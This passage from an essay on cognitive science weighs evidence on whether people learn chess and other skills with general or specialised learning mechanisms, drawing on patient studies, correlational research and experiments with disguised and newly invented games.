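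A single learner might produce the same result by switching between the two grammars. It could easily keep colours and tones apart, but confuse two grammars that used similar items. The difficulty with similar material might then come from mixing up memories rather than from overloading a learner.

Endress accepts that one mechanism might take turns in this way, but thinks it would need to be implausibly complicated. In one experiment, babies heard groups of words such as *dubadu*, *lomomo*, *zavuvu*, and seemed to notice that the last two words had the same internal pattern. A single detector would have to find the pattern within each word, store the results and then compare them. That is more complicated than having a detector at each level, but still possible, since babies can remember things for a few seconds.

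Researchers could teach unfamiliar chess openings to people who were also learning either melodies or patterns in draughts. A third group would learn the openings while listening to random notes, which require attention but contain nothing to learn. If learning melodies slowed progress in chess more than listening to random notes did, chess and melodies would probably share some learning mechanisms. If only learning draughts patterns slowed progress, separate mechanisms for chess and melodies would be more likely.

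### Losing the ability to learn one thing

Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues reported in 2014 on two people, Herschel and Florence, who had severe trouble recognising faces after brain damage. The researchers trained them to tell apart greebles, computer-generated figures that resemble one another about as closely as faces do. Both learned normally, but they did very badly in similar training with faces.

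This is close to what we would expect if people had separate learners, and it involves learning, not just the loss of an old skill. But Herschel and Florence might have an intact general learner that no longer receives good information about faces. To rule this out, researchers would need patients who see the differences between faces normally but still can't learn new faces.

Brain damage can also impair one kind of learning and spare another, in ways that have little to do with subject matter. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues had people predict the weather from cards that were only loosely related to it. People with amnesia gradually improved but remembered little about the training, while people with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but hardly improved at first. People therefore seem to have at least two learning systems, one for habits learned gradually and one for facts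 and events.

A chess player presumably needs two learning systems, one to remember what a teacher said and another to get better at seeing forks. But each system might also work for cookery and law. People would then have two general learning abilities, which would count against the view that all learning is specialised as much as a single general ability would.

Endress's evidence from patients concerns self-control. People with damage on the left side of the brain had trouble with the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They had much less trouble completing a sentence with an irrelevant word. People with damage on the right side showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms, even though both require a person to hold back an obvious response. A chess player who resists capturing a piece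 at once might use either mechanism or another one.

### Fast and slow learners

In 2015 Noam Siegelman and Ram Frost tested whether people who learn well in one task also learn well in others. They used five tasks in which people had to pick up statistical regularities in syllables, other sounds, shapes or a series of responses. According to Endress, performance on the tasks was almost uncorrelated.

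In a similar experiment in 2019, Steven Tompson and colleagues taught people the regularities in a set of abstract pictures, telling them that the pictures represented either people or rock formations. How well participants learned under one description was unrelated to how well they learned under the other, even though the task was otherwise the same.

Unreliable tests can hide a real correlation, though. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

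r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, or roughly how closely people's scores would agree if they took each test twice. If the true correlation is .6 and both reliabilities are .4, the observed correlation will be only .24. The choice of material matters too. In 2018 Siegelman and colleagues found that learning from sounds and learning from shapes *were* related when the sounds were familiar ones, such as a bell.

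Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people have a single learner. Endress points out that people may differ in something that affects every copy of a circuit, such as the chemistry of the connections between neurons. A lack of correlation is therefore better evidence against a single learner than a correlation is for one.

Researchers would have to follow people as they learned chess and several unrelated subjects, and allow for differences in attention, motivation and prior knowledge. They may find that people differ little in how fast they learn. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations of students practising mathematics, science and languages online. The students started at very different levels, but most improved at nearly the same rate, with accuracy rising about 2.5 percentage points each time they practised a skill.

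If that is true of learning in general, some people may seem to learn chess fast mainly because they start with more useful knowledge. Comparing learning rates would then be weak evidence about how many learning abilities people have.

### The same game in disguise

To find out whether people depend on expectations about space, researchers can change how a game looks without changing its structure. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, each of which can be used only once. The first to hold any three that add up to 15 wins. If one arranges the numbers like this, every winning set is a row, a column or a diagonal:

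| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but most people find it much harder without the board. This might be because they have a specialised mechanism for spotting lines at a glance. It might also be because, without the board, they have to do arithmetic and remember who has which numbers.

In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied this kind of disguise with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some versions took people 16 times as long to solve as others, although all had the same underlying structure. They traced much of the difference to how hard the rules were to learn and apply in one's head. A general learner with limited working memory would have the same trouble, so such experiments need to match games for memory load as well as structure.

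Rachit Dubey and colleagues interfered with people's expectations more directly in 2018. They made a simple video game and changed it, for instance by disguising the ladders and keys or turning gravity sideways. People took about two minutes to finish the original and over 20 to finish the most confusing version. But people learn much of what they expect of ladders and keys from experience, including playing other video games, so a general learner that had picked up the same expectations would slow down too.

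Sperber describes cognitive modules as a way to explain abilities that one couldn't predict from a child's surroundings and general learning alone. Animals provide a cleaner example, because experimenters can test them before they have had much experience. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a sound with an electric shock, but they learn to connect a taste with a shock, or a sound with sickness, only with great difficulty, if at all. Endress reports that rats one and five days old showed the same preferences, which makes it unlikely that they had learned them. At least for rats, then, some connections are harder to learn than others even when the evidence for them is equally good.

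### Newly invented games

Chess players have centuries of advice to draw on, so it can be hard to separate what they work out from what they are told. Experiments with new games avoid this problem. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 two-player board games, almost all of which were new to the participants. The games were variations on noughts and crosses that differed in board size, how many pieces a player could place in one turn, and whether completing a line won or lost the game.

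In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. If d is the first estimate and w is the second, the expected result for the first player is (1 − d) × (2w − 1), counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. For example, estimates of 20 per cent for d and 60 per cent for w give an expected result of 0.16.

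Collins and colleagues tried to reproduce these estimates with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It looks only one move ahead and values moves that bring it closer to its own goal or block its opponent. It usually picks a move with a high value, but not always. In the simplest version of this rule, the probability of choosing move i is

P(i) = e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(vₙ))

where v is the value of each move. With three moves worth 2, 1 and 0, the model would choose them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. To judge a game, it plays against itself about six times and looks at the results.

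The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's estimates from game to game. This is about as well as any model could do, because the estimates of one half of the participants accounted for only 82 per cent of the variation in the other half's. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65 per cent, and one that moved at random accounted for 47 per cent. People's estimates were also fairly accurate. In the 78 games where the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

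*People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also found that people could judge how fair and fun new games were after about a minute's thought. In the 2025 study, the game people expected to enjoy most was played on a five-by-five board, and the player who got three in a row lost.

These experiments show that people can evaluate a new game sensibly before practising it. A single set of simple principles could model these evaluations for all 121 games, which is encouraging for people who believe in general mechanisms. But the model relies on a definition of a line and on the assumption that the opponent wants to win. Specialised mechanisms for space and other minds could supply both. In every game Collins and colleagues used, the basic move was to put a piece on an empty square. None of the games violated ordinary expectations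 about space the way the knight's move does in chess.

A later paper, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), compares people's judgements of the 121 games with those of language models. Most of the games are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025) uses the Intuitive Gamer to score more than 450 board games that people invented. Researchers could compare how quickly beginners learn invented games like these and games with randomly generated rules. That could help to test the suspicion that chess is easy to learn because people designed it for one another.

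The most useful experiment would change how chess pieces move. In one version they might travel along clear paths, and in another they might jump to squares that depend on the number of moves played so far. Both versions would have equally long rules and put an equal load on memory. People would practise each version for weeks. If the jumping version was harder at first but people then improved at the same rate in both, they probably started it with less useful knowledge but learned both with the same mechanism. If they kept improving more slowly at the jumping version, or stopped improving early, that would suggest that the learning mechanisms are specialised for ordinary space.
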